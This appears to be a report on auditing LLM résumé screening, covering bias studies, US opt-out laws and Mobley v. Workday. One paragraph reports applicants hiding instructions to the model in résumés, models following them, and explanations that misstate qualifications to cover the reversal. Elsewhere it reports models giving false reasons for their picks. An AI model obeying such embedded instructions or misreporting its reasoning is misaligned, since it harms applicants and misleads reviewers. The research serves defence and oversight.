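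Employers that rank applicants may also force the model to choose between résumés. The order of the résumés can then harm applicants even if the model has no preference between groups. Roy and colleagues found an order effect in the other direction. All four of their models picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second, and two picked it less than half the time when it came first. Auditors can detect order effects by running each comparison in both orders.

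The choice of baseline can also hide an effect. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with a version that had no name. One Gemini model rated an underqualified applicant lower when the résumé had any name, whether Black, Hispanic or white. Comparing only the named groups could miss this penalty. The penalty also means that an audit of anonymised résumés may not apply to an employer that leaves the names on.

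### Bias in a summary

When a model summarises résumés instead of scoring them, there is no selection rate to audit. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) studied 982,656 summaries that four models wrote about invented applicants for real jobs. Each applicant appeared under eight names that signalled different combinations of race and gender. The models had to write three sentences of fact and a fourth on how well the applicant fitted the job.

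The factual sentences barely changed when the applicant's name changed. The fourth sentence usually changed little too, but it occasionally changed a lot, especially in the three open-weight models. For one chief executive job, a Llama model wrote of "the ability to direct staff" when the applicant had an Asian woman's name and of "staff management" when the same applicant had a Black man's name. A classifier that measures how strongly a text presents someone as taking charge scored the first sentence 0.08 and the second 0.90.

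Two of the four models then rated each applicant's fit out of ten. When they read the résumés directly, some groups consistently scored higher than others. When they read only the fourth sentence, the group differences almost vanished, but ratings of the same applicant varied more from name to name. GPT-4o-mini's eight ratings differed by at least two points for 14.0 percent of applicants when it read only that sentence, compared with 5.4 percent when it read the résumé and 5.9 percent when it read the full summary. The factual sentences therefore seem to offset most of the added variation, though less so where the fourth sentence varied most. No human recruiters took part, so the effect on people's decisions is unknown.

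A model with this kind of variation can still pass a bias audit. For example, an audit might test eight applicants under the same eight names, with each applicant failing under just one name, a different one for each applicant. Each name would then have a pass rate of seven out of eight, and the impact ratio would be 1.00, even though every applicant's result depends on the name.

Some of this variation is random. Between 72 and 88 percent of the cases with unusually large differences between names also varied unusually when the researchers ran the same name twice. Running each summary twice would therefore flag most of these cases for a closer look, without any data on race or gender.

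### Does the model pick the better applicant?

A tool that chose at random would pass a bias audit. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs can recognise the better of two applicants. They used LLMs to write résumés that met every requirement in a real job advert, then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones, so that one résumé in each pair was better by design. Nine models could choose either résumé or decline to choose.

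| Model | Correct when one qualification differed | Correct when three differed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

The ranges cover two sets of résumés, one written by Claude and one by Gemini. For the median model, 93 percent of errors were refusals to choose. An employer could refer those cases to a person, unless the software requires the model to choose.

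When two applicants were equally qualified, most models still chose one over the other in more than 10 percent of pairs that signalled race or gender. They sometimes gave false reasons, such as better formatting. When required to choose, the models picked white men least often overall, though GPT-5's choices were close to even.

Accuracy fell by an average of 9 points when the researchers used real résumés from Reddit. Roy and colleagues found a similar weakness with checklists. The rate at which models detected missing required qualifications ranged from 26 to 87 percent. Neither study measured how well the chosen applicants would do the job.

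### Résumés written for a machine

Applicants use LLMs too, and the employer's model may prefer its own writing. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés from before LLMs were common and had several models rewrite the opening summary. Each model then chose between its own version and the human one. If $p$ is the probability that it picks its own, the researchers' measure of bias is

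$$p-(1-p) = 2p-1$$

With writing quality controlled for, major models showed a bias of 67 to 82 percent toward summaries they had generated, meaning they picked their own version about 84 to 91 percent of the time. In simulated hiring, applicants who used the employer's model were 23 to 60 percent more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own summaries. The models compared only the summaries, so the effect may be smaller when they read whole résumés. Telling the model to ignore who wrote the text, or adding the votes of smaller models, reduced the bias by 17 to 63 percent. A standard bias audit would not look for this problem, because people who write their own résumés are not a protected group.

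Some applicants hide instructions to the model in their résumés. Roy and colleagues tested four models, and without protection three of them often followed such instructions. Clearly marking the résumé as material to assess could cut the rate from about 96 percent to below 6 percent, but one model kept following the instructions under a protection that worked well for others. The researchers also tested requests from staff who had no authority to change the hiring rules. In all 93 cases where an improper request of either kind reversed a decision, the model's explanation also contained a new fault, such as recording a missing qualification as met. A reviewer who relied on the explanation could miss the manipulation.

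### From name tests to adverse impact

Anzenberg and colleagues tested nine LLMs on real applicants, as a bias audit would. All four researchers work for Eightfold, which sells a hiring model called Match Score. They took about 10,000 candidate-job pairings from 2023 and 2024, removed names and other personal details, and had each LLM score the candidates. With the median score as the cut-off, the lowest impact ratio between racial groups ranged from 0.64 to 0.81, depending on the model. GPT-4o passed 76.6 percent of Asian, 68.5 percent of white, 65.9 percent of Black and 59.3 percent of Native American candidates. Names cannot have caused these gaps, because the researchers removed them before scoring.

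Match Score performed best, with a ratio of 0.96 and higher accuracy. But Eightfold designed the test, supplied the data and counted candidates as successful if the employer had invited them to an on-site interview, offered them a job or hired them. If recruiters had seen Match Scores when they made those decisions, the accuracy comparison would favour Eightfold's product.

A name test and an impact ratio measure different things. Let $s_W$ and $s_B$ be the selection rates of white and Black applicants, and let $s_B^{*}$ be the rate at which the same Black applicants would pass if their résumés carried white names. Then

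$$s_W - s_B = (s_W - s_B^{*}) + (s_B^{*} - s_B)$$

A paired-résumé test estimates the second bracket, which is the effect of the name. The first bracket comes from everything else in the résumés. Suppose that 50 percent of white applicants and 39 percent of Black applicants pass, and that 38 percent of the Black applicants would pass if their résumés had white names. The paired-résumé test would show a one-point advantage for Black applicants, but the impact ratio would be 0.78 (39/50).

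The rest of the résumé may reflect real differences in experience, or it may contain clues to race that have little to do with the job. When Chen and Xiao gave models résumés without names, the models identified the intended background from activities and interests 76 percent of the time, but scores for minority and Anglo applicants differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. Karvonen and Marks, however, found that models favoured applicants affiliated with Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black universities, over those affiliated with Georgetown or Emory.

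If a model fails a name test that accounts for order effects and chance, that is strong evidence that it treats people differently because of race or gender, but passing is only weak evidence that it has no adverse impact. An employer would need to test for adverse impact as well, because none of these studies ran both tests on the same model and applicants, so they can't show how well one result predicts the other.

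### What a passed audit is worth after an update

New York requires a new audit every year, but an LLM can change several times in a year. Gao and colleagues tested two Llama models released four months apart, and the gap in favour of Black names fell from 3.01 points in the first to almost zero in the second. The models also differed in size, so the second was not a simple update, but an employer could have replaced one with the other and kept the same instructions. Roy and colleagues warn that changing the model, the instructions, the type of answer or the screening rules can invalidate an earlier decision to use the system.

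The employer can still repeat the old audit's test on the new version before switching, and can keep using the old version while the developer offers it. Anzenberg and colleagues paid between $0.80 and $21 per 1,000 assessments, depending on the model. At those prices, repeating a test as large as Gao's test for race would cost roughly $40 to $1,000.

Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, argue that manual audits are too slow to keep up with model retraining. All but one of them work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. In their system, LLMs write the test résumés, and software calculates nine measures and issues a report marked pass, investigate or fail. In a demonstration with 100 invented candidates, the scores and shortlists stayed within tolerance, but two ranking measures had borderline results, including one for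 the neutral résumés. For executives and lawyers, the reports can also compare the results with a looser threshold, which the system labels as looser. Even so, a company that chooses both the test and the threshold has ample opportunity to game the audit.

If the employer keeps rewriting its instructions until the new model passes the same test, it may be D-hacking, and the result may not hold for other résumés. Castleman and colleagues' method reduces this risk because it can generate new pairs from current job adverts. Calculating a new impact ratio for real applicants takes longer, because the employer has to wait until enough people have applied under the new version.

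## Notice and the right to opt out

A bias audit protects applicants only if somebody acts on the result. Notice and opt-out rules leave part of this to the applicants. The employer tells them that it uses a screening tool, and anyone who distrusts the tool can ask for an alternative. Several US jurisdictions have such rules, but few applicants can insist that a person assess them instead.

### What happens to an applicant who refuses

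| Rule | What refusal leads to |
|---|---|
| New York City, enforced since July 2023 | Nothing, unless the employer agrees to an alternative |
| Illinois video interviews, since January 2020 | No AI assessment, and possibly no assessment at all |
| Disability accommodation | A modified assessment, which may be a human one |
| California, from January 2027 | A human assessment, but employers can often avoid offering the opt-out |
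| Colorado, from January 2027 | No opt-out among the law's main elements, which include human review |

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) seems to offer applicants more than they get. The required notice must "allow a candidate to request an alternative selection process or accommodation". But under the department's later rule, an employer can explain how to request an alternative process and then turn down every request.

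Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act requires employers to get applicants' consent before the applicants record an interview that AI will analyse. Employers must also explain beforehand how the AI works and what kinds of characteristics it assesses. They may not use AI to evaluate anyone who refuses. However, the Act does not require a person to watch the video instead, so an employer could drop the applicant.

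Applicants with disabilities have a stronger claim. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer must provide a reasonable accommodation unless doing so would cause undue hardship. The accommodation might be a human interviewer, but it could also be captions, extra time or a different test. The applicant has to know enough about the assessment to ask in time and reveal that she needs help. Even then she may not get it, as the deaf applicant's complaint against Intuit alleges.

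California's privacy regulator has gone furthest towards a general right to opt out. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, including in hiring, and employers have until January 1, 2027 to comply. An employer need not offer the opt-out if applicants can appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision. The employer is also exempt if it uses the tool solely to assess how well someone would do the job, provided that the tool works for this purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Since vendors usually sell screening tools for this purpose, the second exception could cover much of hiring.

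Colorado replaced its law before the original took effect. The 2024 version was due to start on June 30, 2026, but a federal court blocked its enforcement in April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. It covers tools that "materially influence" important decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, though a lawsuit by the AI developer x.AI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* lists the main elements as transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review, which do not include a right to refuse the tool in advance.

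Other recent laws also emphasise notice rather than a right to opt out. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI for a wider range of employment decisions, but the state has postponed the detailed rules. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires written notice of the tool's purpose and the data it uses. Legislators removed an earlier provision for telling people about a right to opt out of data processing (Cunningham and Witt, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026).

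### The argument for opt-outs

An opt-out could protect applicants in general, and not just the person who uses it, if four things happen:

1. Applicants learn that the employer uses a screening tool.
2. They understand it well enough to decide whether to accept it.
3. They can refuse it and still get a fair assessment.
4. Enough of them refuse that employers fix or drop bad tools.

New York's law depends on similar reasoning. Wright and colleagues say its theory is that informed job seekers, along with the risk of federal enforcement, will push employers towards less biased tools. They point out that a job seeker always has one way to opt out, which is not to apply. But she then avoids the tool only by giving up her chance at the job.

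Many applicants never learn about the tool. Trained students rarely found the notices New York requires, and people may not know even after they have been evaluated. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), an experiment with 1,919 people, about one in eight were not sure whether an AI had evaluated them before.

Applicants who do find a notice may not learn enough from it to decide whether to opt out. Only three of the notices that Wright and colleagues collected mentioned the types of data involved. An applicant might find the impact ratio for her group in an audit report, but not how the tool would score her own application or whether she would do better with a recruiter. Wright and colleagues compare the system to online privacy notices, which would take each person hundreds of hours a year to read.

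Nobody appears to have published a count of opt-outs under any of these laws. New York doesn't require employers to record or report requests for an alternative, and the California and Colorado rules don't apply yet.

Telling jobseekers that AI is used may lead some to stay away altogether. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* describes a field experiment that randomly varied what 4,562 jobseekers were told about how they would be matched with employers. Participation was about a quarter lower when the researchers disclosed the use of AI than when they described human matching or didn't say who or what would do the matching.

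A loss of that size might worry an employer that struggles to fill jobs, but one with as many applications per job as those in the pymetrics study could lose a quarter of them and still have more than its recruiters could read. It would have little reason to change its tool unless it was losing the applicants it most wanted. The New York employers that gave up screening tools seem to have done so to avoid legal trouble, not because applicants refused to be screened by them.

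### Choosing between a recruiter and an AI interviewer

One large experiment let some applicants choose between a human recruiter and an AI voice agent. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for US and European firms. Between March and June 2025, they randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two.

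The voice agent used a large language model to interview applicants by phone. It followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Whether the AI or a recruiter conducted the interview, a human recruiter then reviewed the conversation and the applicant's scores on language and analytical tests and decided whether to make an offer.

| Assigned interviewer | Applications | Received an offer | Started the job | Still employed after a month |
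|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 13,557 | 8.70% | 5.63% | 4.62% |
| AI | 40,103 | 9.73% | 6.62% | 5.42% |

Applicants assigned to the AI interviewer were 12 percent more likely to get an offer, 18 percent more likely to start and 17 percent more likely to be employed a month later than those assigned to a recruiter, all statistically significant differences. One reason may be that the AI drew out more of what recruiters wanted to know. In the transcripts, it covered 6.8 topics per interview on average, compared with 5.5 for the recruiters. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the productivity of the people hired did not decline.

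These results compare two groups that had no choice, so they don't show the effect of offering one. Subtracting these groups from the paper's totals leaves 1,236 offers for the 13,396 applications in the choice group, a rate of 9.2 percent, which is between the other two groups' rates.

Of the applicants who made a choice, 78 percent chose the AI. The figure was 82 percent among remote applicants and 69 percent among those who came to a recruitment site. Convenience probably explains much of this, because the AI could interview people whenever they liked, including right after the invitation. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* also suggests that applicants saw the AI as fairer and more standardised. Even among surveyed applicants who expected AI to affect them badly at work, 65 percent chose it.

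Applicants' experience may support the view that the AI was fairer. In a survey after the interviews, 3.3 percent of those assigned to the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0 percent of those assigned to a recruiter. But fewer than 100 people reported such discrimination, and only 14 percent of the applicants who received the survey completed it.

The way PSG offered the choice may have led more applicants to choose the AI. Applicants who did not respond to the invitation in time got a call from the voice agent, which explained how it worked and then asked them to choose. About 5 percent of the AI interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to the AI. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position at PSG after the study was complete, though the company had no role in the analysis.

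More importantly, applicants were choosing only who would ask the questions, since a person would make the decision either way. They might choose differently if the alternative to a recruiter were software that could reject them.

Still, the result makes it hard to assume that applicants will keep screening tools in check by opting out. Everyone in the choice group could choose a human alternative, but only 22 percent of those who made a choice did. The AI's popularity also doesn't show that the tool treats groups equally, since a person can reasonably prefer an earlier interview without knowing anything about impact ratios.

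### What a refusal tells the employer

The applicants who chose the AI scored slightly lower than those who chose a recruiter on tests of language (3.14 versus 3.37 out of 6) and analytical skills (47.5 versus 49.8 out of 100). An employer that knew this could treat the choice as evidence about an applicant.

Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi used data from the experiment to model how letting applicants choose their interview would affect hiring, as Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes. If employers ignore the choice, applicants benefit from picking the interview in which they expect to do better, and more of them get jobs. If employers consider the choice without applicants knowing, strong applicants gain and weak ones lose. If everyone knows that the choice counts, weak applicants are still worse off than under random assignment.

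The model concerns interviewers, but recruiters can also draw conclusions from an opt-out request. A recruiter who sees that an applicant refused an automated test may wonder what the applicant was trying to hide. A rule could reduce this risk by requiring employers to keep the request from whoever makes the hiring decision. PSG did something similar for remote interviews, where recruiters knew who had conducted the interview but not whether the applicant had chosen that interviewer.

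### Why individual refusals cannot close a group gap

An applicant sees only her own result. If a tool recommends 50 percent of white applicants and 35 percent of Black applicants, a Black applicant it rejects can't tell whether she would have passed a fairer tool. To see the gap, she would need the selection rates for each group, which the employer or vendor holds. Opting out doesn't help anyone else discover the gap either.

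Refusals also do little to repair it. Let $t$ be the tool's selection rate for a group and $h$ the rate at which human reviewers would select the same people. If a share $q$ of the group opts out, and those who do are typical of the group, its overall selection rate becomes

$$(1-q)\,t + q\,h$$

Suppose human reviewers would select 50 percent of white applicants and 45 percent of Black applicants. If 5 percent of each group opts out of the tool, the rate for Black applicants rises from 35 to 35.5 percent, and the impact ratio from 0.70 to 0.71. Half of the Black applicants would have to opt out to bring the ratio to 0.80. These applicants would also have to guess correctly that the human reviewers were fairer. If the reviewers were more biased than the tool, opting out would widen the gap.

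When applicants have no other way to be assessed and withdraw instead, the audit result can improve without any improvement in hiring. Suppose 1,000 Black applicants apply and the tool recommends 350 of them, or 35 percent, compared with 50 percent of white applicants. If 125 of the Black applicants it would have rejected decide not to apply, it recommends 350 of the remaining 875, or 40 percent. The ratio between the two groups' rates rises from 0.70 to 0.80, which passes the four-fifths rule, although the same number of Black applicants advance.

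An opt-out is more useful to someone who knows a specific reason a tool would misjudge her, such as an accent that speech recognition often gets wrong. She may know this even if the auditor has no data on people like her, and a human interview could solve her problem without any change to the tool.

Finding a gap between groups requires records that cover every applicant. Illinois added a reporting requirement to its video interview law in 2022. Employers that rely solely on AI analysis to decide whom to invite to an in-person interview must report the race and ethnicity of those who do and don't advance, and a state agency must check the data each year for signs of racial bias. The requirement applies whether or not any applicant refuses AI analysis, but an employer can avoid it by having a recruiter take part in the decision.

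## Mobley v. Workday and what lawsuits can reach

An applicant who suspects a screening tool treated her unfairly can also sue, and a court can order companies to hand over records they don't publish. The leading US case is *Mobley v. Workday*, which Derek Mobley filed in the federal court in San Francisco in February 2023. Judge Rita Lin has since decided who may sue Workday and under which laws, but she has not decided whether its software discriminates.

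### More than 100 rejections

Workday sells human resources software that large employers use to receive and sort job applications. In 2024, people submitted more than 356 million applications through its recruiting product, and employers made more than 27 million offers, according to a Workday witness's testimony cited by the plaintiffs, as the radio station Dayton's BIN 1340 reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026).

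Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges that he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies using Workday's screening tools, and that every company rejected him, sometimes within hours. His résumé lists Morehouse, a historically Black college, which could indicate his race. The plaintiffs also allege that Workday trains its tools on employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce biases. Workday disputes this and says its tools consider only job qualifications.

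A long run of rejections is weak evidence of discrimination by itself. The witness's figures work out to about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance, about one in 3,000 people who applied for 100 jobs would be rejected from all of them. If the chance were 1 in 100, as it may be for sought-after jobs, 37 percent would be. Mobley therefore has to show a difference in outcomes between groups of applicants. His case now rests on disparate impact, because Lin rejected the claims that Workday intended to discriminate.

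### The vendor as the employer's agent

Mobley had applied to Workday's customers, not to Workday, so his lawyers had to explain why employment law covered the company. They argued that Workday was an employment agency. Lin dismissed that claim because nothing in the complaint supported the idea that Workday recruited or solicited candidates, as Mondaq's *Mobley v. Workday* explains.

They also argued that Workday was an agent of the employers. Federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. The EEOC filed a brief in support. According to *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers*, the agency said a vendor may be an agent if an employer relies on the results of a selection procedure the vendor administers.

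Before a hearing in May 2024, Lin asked whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold a service that screened out everyone who had attended a historically Black college. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* says the question suggests she was worried about letting vendors escape liability. An employer unaware of the filter could truthfully deny intent to discriminate, and the vendor could argue that it wasn't the employer.

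On July 12, 2024, Lin allowed the agent claims to proceed. She held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday's tools their traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to interviews (Law and the Workplace, *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Mobley still has to prove them.

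Under the ruling, Workday is not liable as an employer's agent when its software merely applies criteria that the employer chose. Lin restated this limit in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Similarly, if an employer sorts applicants by age in a spreadsheet and refuses to interview the older ones, the maker of the spreadsheet is not liable as the employer's agent. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, advises employers to be able to show which AI features they turned on, what criteria they set and why.

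That line is harder to draw for an LLM decision aid, because the model interprets the criteria an employer gives it. For example, an employer might tell a model to prefer "recent experience", and the model might mark down everyone who graduated before 2000.

### From one plaintiff to 15,000

In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects people aged 40 and over. People have to opt in to a collective action. This one is open to those who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and who were "denied employment recommendations", which means that

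- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application;
- the result was not a recommendation to hire; and
- the employer received that result, or Workday rejected the application automatically.

The standard for preliminary approval is low, and the only consequence of approval is that potential members receive notice of the case. Workday objected that it doesn't recommend anyone, so the collective had no members. Lin pointed to Workday's website, which advertised AI-driven job recommendations, and to the company's description of Candidate Skills Match. This feature compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She wrote that a "low" could count as a denied recommendation, but left the parties to discuss exactly what counts as one.

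Workday also objected that the effects would vary between employers. Lin answered that plaintiffs can use statistics to prove the net effect of a single policy, even if it has no effect at some employers. This allows a joint case, but adverse impact in individual jobs can disappear in a net figure, as it did in the pooled pymetrics figures. Plaintiffs who rely on one national figure might fail to prove harm that some of them suffered, but most could not afford to sue over each job separately.

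The complaint also alleges that pymetrics assessments reach employers through a Workday feature called the Assessment Connector. Workday told the court that this feature only links employers to other companies' AI.

In March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that the age law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Bussing treats the argument as hopeless and guesses that Workday was trying to delay the case. But federal appeals courts had accepted the same argument in *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds* (2016) and *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019). Those decisions don't bind a court in California, though a higher court could still side with Workday. In July Lin refused to let the company appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

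The March order also dismissed California claims by plaintiffs who lived elsewhere. They amended their complaint to allege that Workday designed, trained and operated its tools from its California headquarters. On June 22, 2026, Lin ruled that this was enough for the claims to proceed for now, even for jobs in other states and countries, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. She also rejected the argument that Workday could be liable under California law only if its customer was. Under that law, an agent can be directly liable for its own conduct, as Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains.

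The June ruling also revived a disability claim. One plaintiff has asthma and has survived cancer. In March, Lin found that the complaint did not allege the software could detect either condition. The amended complaint alleges that the software could detect proxies for them, such as gaps in employment. Lin dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it.

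In September the plaintiffs asked to turn the case into a class action over race, sex, age and disability. On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to undo the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined by then. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Lin will hear the two motions on March 9, 2027.

### The "customers decide" defence

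In the November filings, Workday describes itself as a software vendor that made none of the decisions the plaintiffs challenge. It says that each customer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features, and that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject. A court would therefore have to examine Workday's role job by job.

This has not worked as a legal argument so far. Lin has held that software can take part in a decision without making the final one. It could still succeed as a factual claim if recruiters really do consider applicants independently of the labels. Employers' records could settle that, but the plaintiffs' allegations and Workday's description of its product cannot.

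The time between an application and its rejection is the easiest record to misread. A rejection within an hour suggests that nobody read the application, but it may have come from a screening question the employer wrote. Software that only applies such a question would be grouped with spreadsheets under Lin's distinction. A recruiter may also have rejected everyone left on a list with one click. The time is useful only alongside a record of which rule or person triggered the rejection.

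The number of low-ranked applications that recruiters opened would be more revealing. Suppose 1,000 people over 40 and 1,000 younger people apply, and the software labels 300 of the older group and 450 of the younger group "strong" or "good". A recruiter opens only those files and interviews one in five from each group, or 60 older and 90 younger applicants. She treated everyone she considered the same way, and she formally made every decision, but the impact ratio is still 0.67, and the whole gap comes from the labels. If she had opened all 2,000 files and ignored the labels, the software would have had no effect.

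Override logs would also show how often recruiters advanced a "low" candidate or rejected a "strong" one. Even with these logs, it would be hard to separate a label's influence from the applicant's quality, since a good recruiter and a good tool would often agree. If the software bases its labels on a finer score, an expert could compare applicants who scored just above and just below the boundary between "fair" and "good". These applicants should be almost equally qualified, so a jump in interview rates at the boundary would show that the label itself changed decisions.

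Workday makes its own comparison, saying that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because people who join a lawsuit about rejections will mostly report rejections, whichever employers they applied to. A better test would compare the selection rates of older and younger applicants at the same employer before and after it enabled the feature.

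### What the plaintiffs could and could not obtain

New York's audit reports leave out age and disability. *Discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant evidence, can reveal much that an applicant could not learn from a published audit. In this case it has produced Workday's account of how Candidate Skills Match works and testimony about the number of applications. Workday also acknowledged that it can see which customers have enabled AI features and, if a customer consents, look up the score an applicant received.

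The plaintiffs have not obtained the most useful records, however. On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data. CDF Labor Law (2026) explains that Workday did not have the necessary control over the data because its contracts say that customers own it. A year earlier, Lin had thought Workday could probably retrieve such data to notify people about the case, because the contracts make an exception for court orders. The plaintiffs can try to get records from the employers, but there are hundreds of them.

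Beeler also denied the plaintiffs access to Workday's bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that she found the data protected by attorney-client privilege because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results to give legal advice. Houston Harbaugh, a law firm, reports that the privilege also covers the testing code and the results. PYMNTS, summarising an article by other lawyers, says that Workday had to produce historical data behind its bias audits, which is hard to reconcile with these accounts unless it refers to different data. Beeler did order Workday to produce federal compliance records about its own workforce.

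These gaps now help Workday. In November it argued that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age, because the data from discovery did not include it, and that there was no evidence its AI had scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. Both statements may be accurate, but any scores are in systems that Workday hosts for its customers, and applicants cannot look up their own.

The case has also been slow. The hearing on a class action will take place more than four years after Mobley sued, and a trial would come later. The plaintiffs' lawyers may be partly to blame. Law360 reports that Lin told them in January 2026 that the evidence suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel". If Lin undoes the collective, its members will have to pursue their age claims individually, and many will probably give up. Few other applicants have sued over such tools, partly because they don't know when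 employers use AI, according to Claims Journal.

What an applicant must show also depends on the remedy she seeks. If she wants the court to stop a practice, she must show that it denied her an equal chance to compete and that she intends to apply through Workday again, but not that she would have got the job. To claim damages, she may have to show that she was qualified.

### Why liability both strengthens and hides audits

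A bad ratio in a New York audit is a risk to an employer mainly because applicants can use it in a discrimination suit. *Mobley* extends this risk to vendors. If the agent theory survives, a vendor that ignores a disparity could be sued by applicants across its whole customer base, so vendors have good reason to test their tools.

A vendor also has good reason to have its lawyers run the tests, because privilege can keep the results from plaintiffs. Workday says publicly that it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups, but the plaintiffs cannot see the tests of Candidate Skills Match that it ran under its lawyers' direction. Courts generally don't let a party rely on privileged evidence it has withheld, so Workday may be unable to use those tests in its defence. Applicants and employers still have no way to check the company's account of the results. A law that required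 independent tests and publication would make it harder for vendors to keep results secret, but it would also give plaintiffs evidence to use against them, and vendors would have an incentive to choose the least demanding test the law allowed.

### The federal retreat and the states

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the EEOC had already withdrawn the guidance on AI and adverse impact that it had cited when it supported Mobley. The EEOC later gave instructions to close charges that alleged only disparate impact. The Justice Department also issued an opinion against the Uniform Guidelines, and the EEOC plans to rescind them.

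This removes an agency that could investigate without waiting for applicants to find a lawyer, though it does not end Mobley's case. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* advises employers to monitor their results for disparate impact regardless of the order.

State law has become more important as a result. On September 17, 2026, attorneys general from 14 states issued joint guidance stating that disparate-impact liability remains valid under both state and federal law, according to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026). The June ruling in *Mobley* could also let applicants from anywhere sue a vendor under California law if it runs its tools from that state.

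An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect since January 2026, bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in recruitment, hiring, promotion and other employment decisions. It also bars them from using zip codes as a proxy for such a group. Applicants don't have to prove intent, and the rule doesn't depend on federal policy. But the amendment doesn't require a bias audit, so an applicant would still need to find evidence of the discriminatory effect.

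Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, calls it the strictest employer-liability provision in any US state. Its practical effect may be modest, since employers were already responsible for the selection methods they chose. But it does stop employers from defending themselves by blaming the software, and the agent theory in *Mobley* is an attempt to stop vendors from blaming the employer in turn.

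Applicants suing Eightfold, the vendor of Match Score, do not have to prove a disparity. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in a California court in January 2026, they allege that the company compiles data about people, some of it from social media, and scores their likely success. They say this makes Eightfold a consumer reporting agency, like a company that sells credit reports or background checks. Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer must normally give an applicant a copy of such a report before rejecting her because of it, and she can dispute errors. If the theory succeeds, applicants could see and challenge the reports about them even if the software's impact ratios showed no disparity.

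## Do reviewers correct a biased recommendation? Two experiments

Workday's defence, like any employer's promise of a human decision, depends on recruiters judging applicants for themselves, whatever label the software attaches. Two large experiments tested whether people do this by showing them biased recommendations and recording whom they chose. In the United States, members of the public mostly copied the bias. HR and banking professionals in Germany and Italy took much less notice of the advice, but it still changed which groups they favoured.

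### Why people follow bad advice

Research on automation bias began with aircraft cockpits in the 1990s. According to Longterm Wiki, Mosier and Skitka (1996) found that experienced pilots followed automated advice that contradicted their training if the system had worked well before. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training or instructions do not prevent it.

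Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms, which can operate together. One is that people may search less for other evidence once they have a recommendation. For example, a recruiter who would have compared four work histories might instead read the recommendation, find a fact that fits it and move on. Searching less seems to matter in hiring, because in one applicant-selection experiment, people who checked more of the underlying information also chose more suitable candidates.

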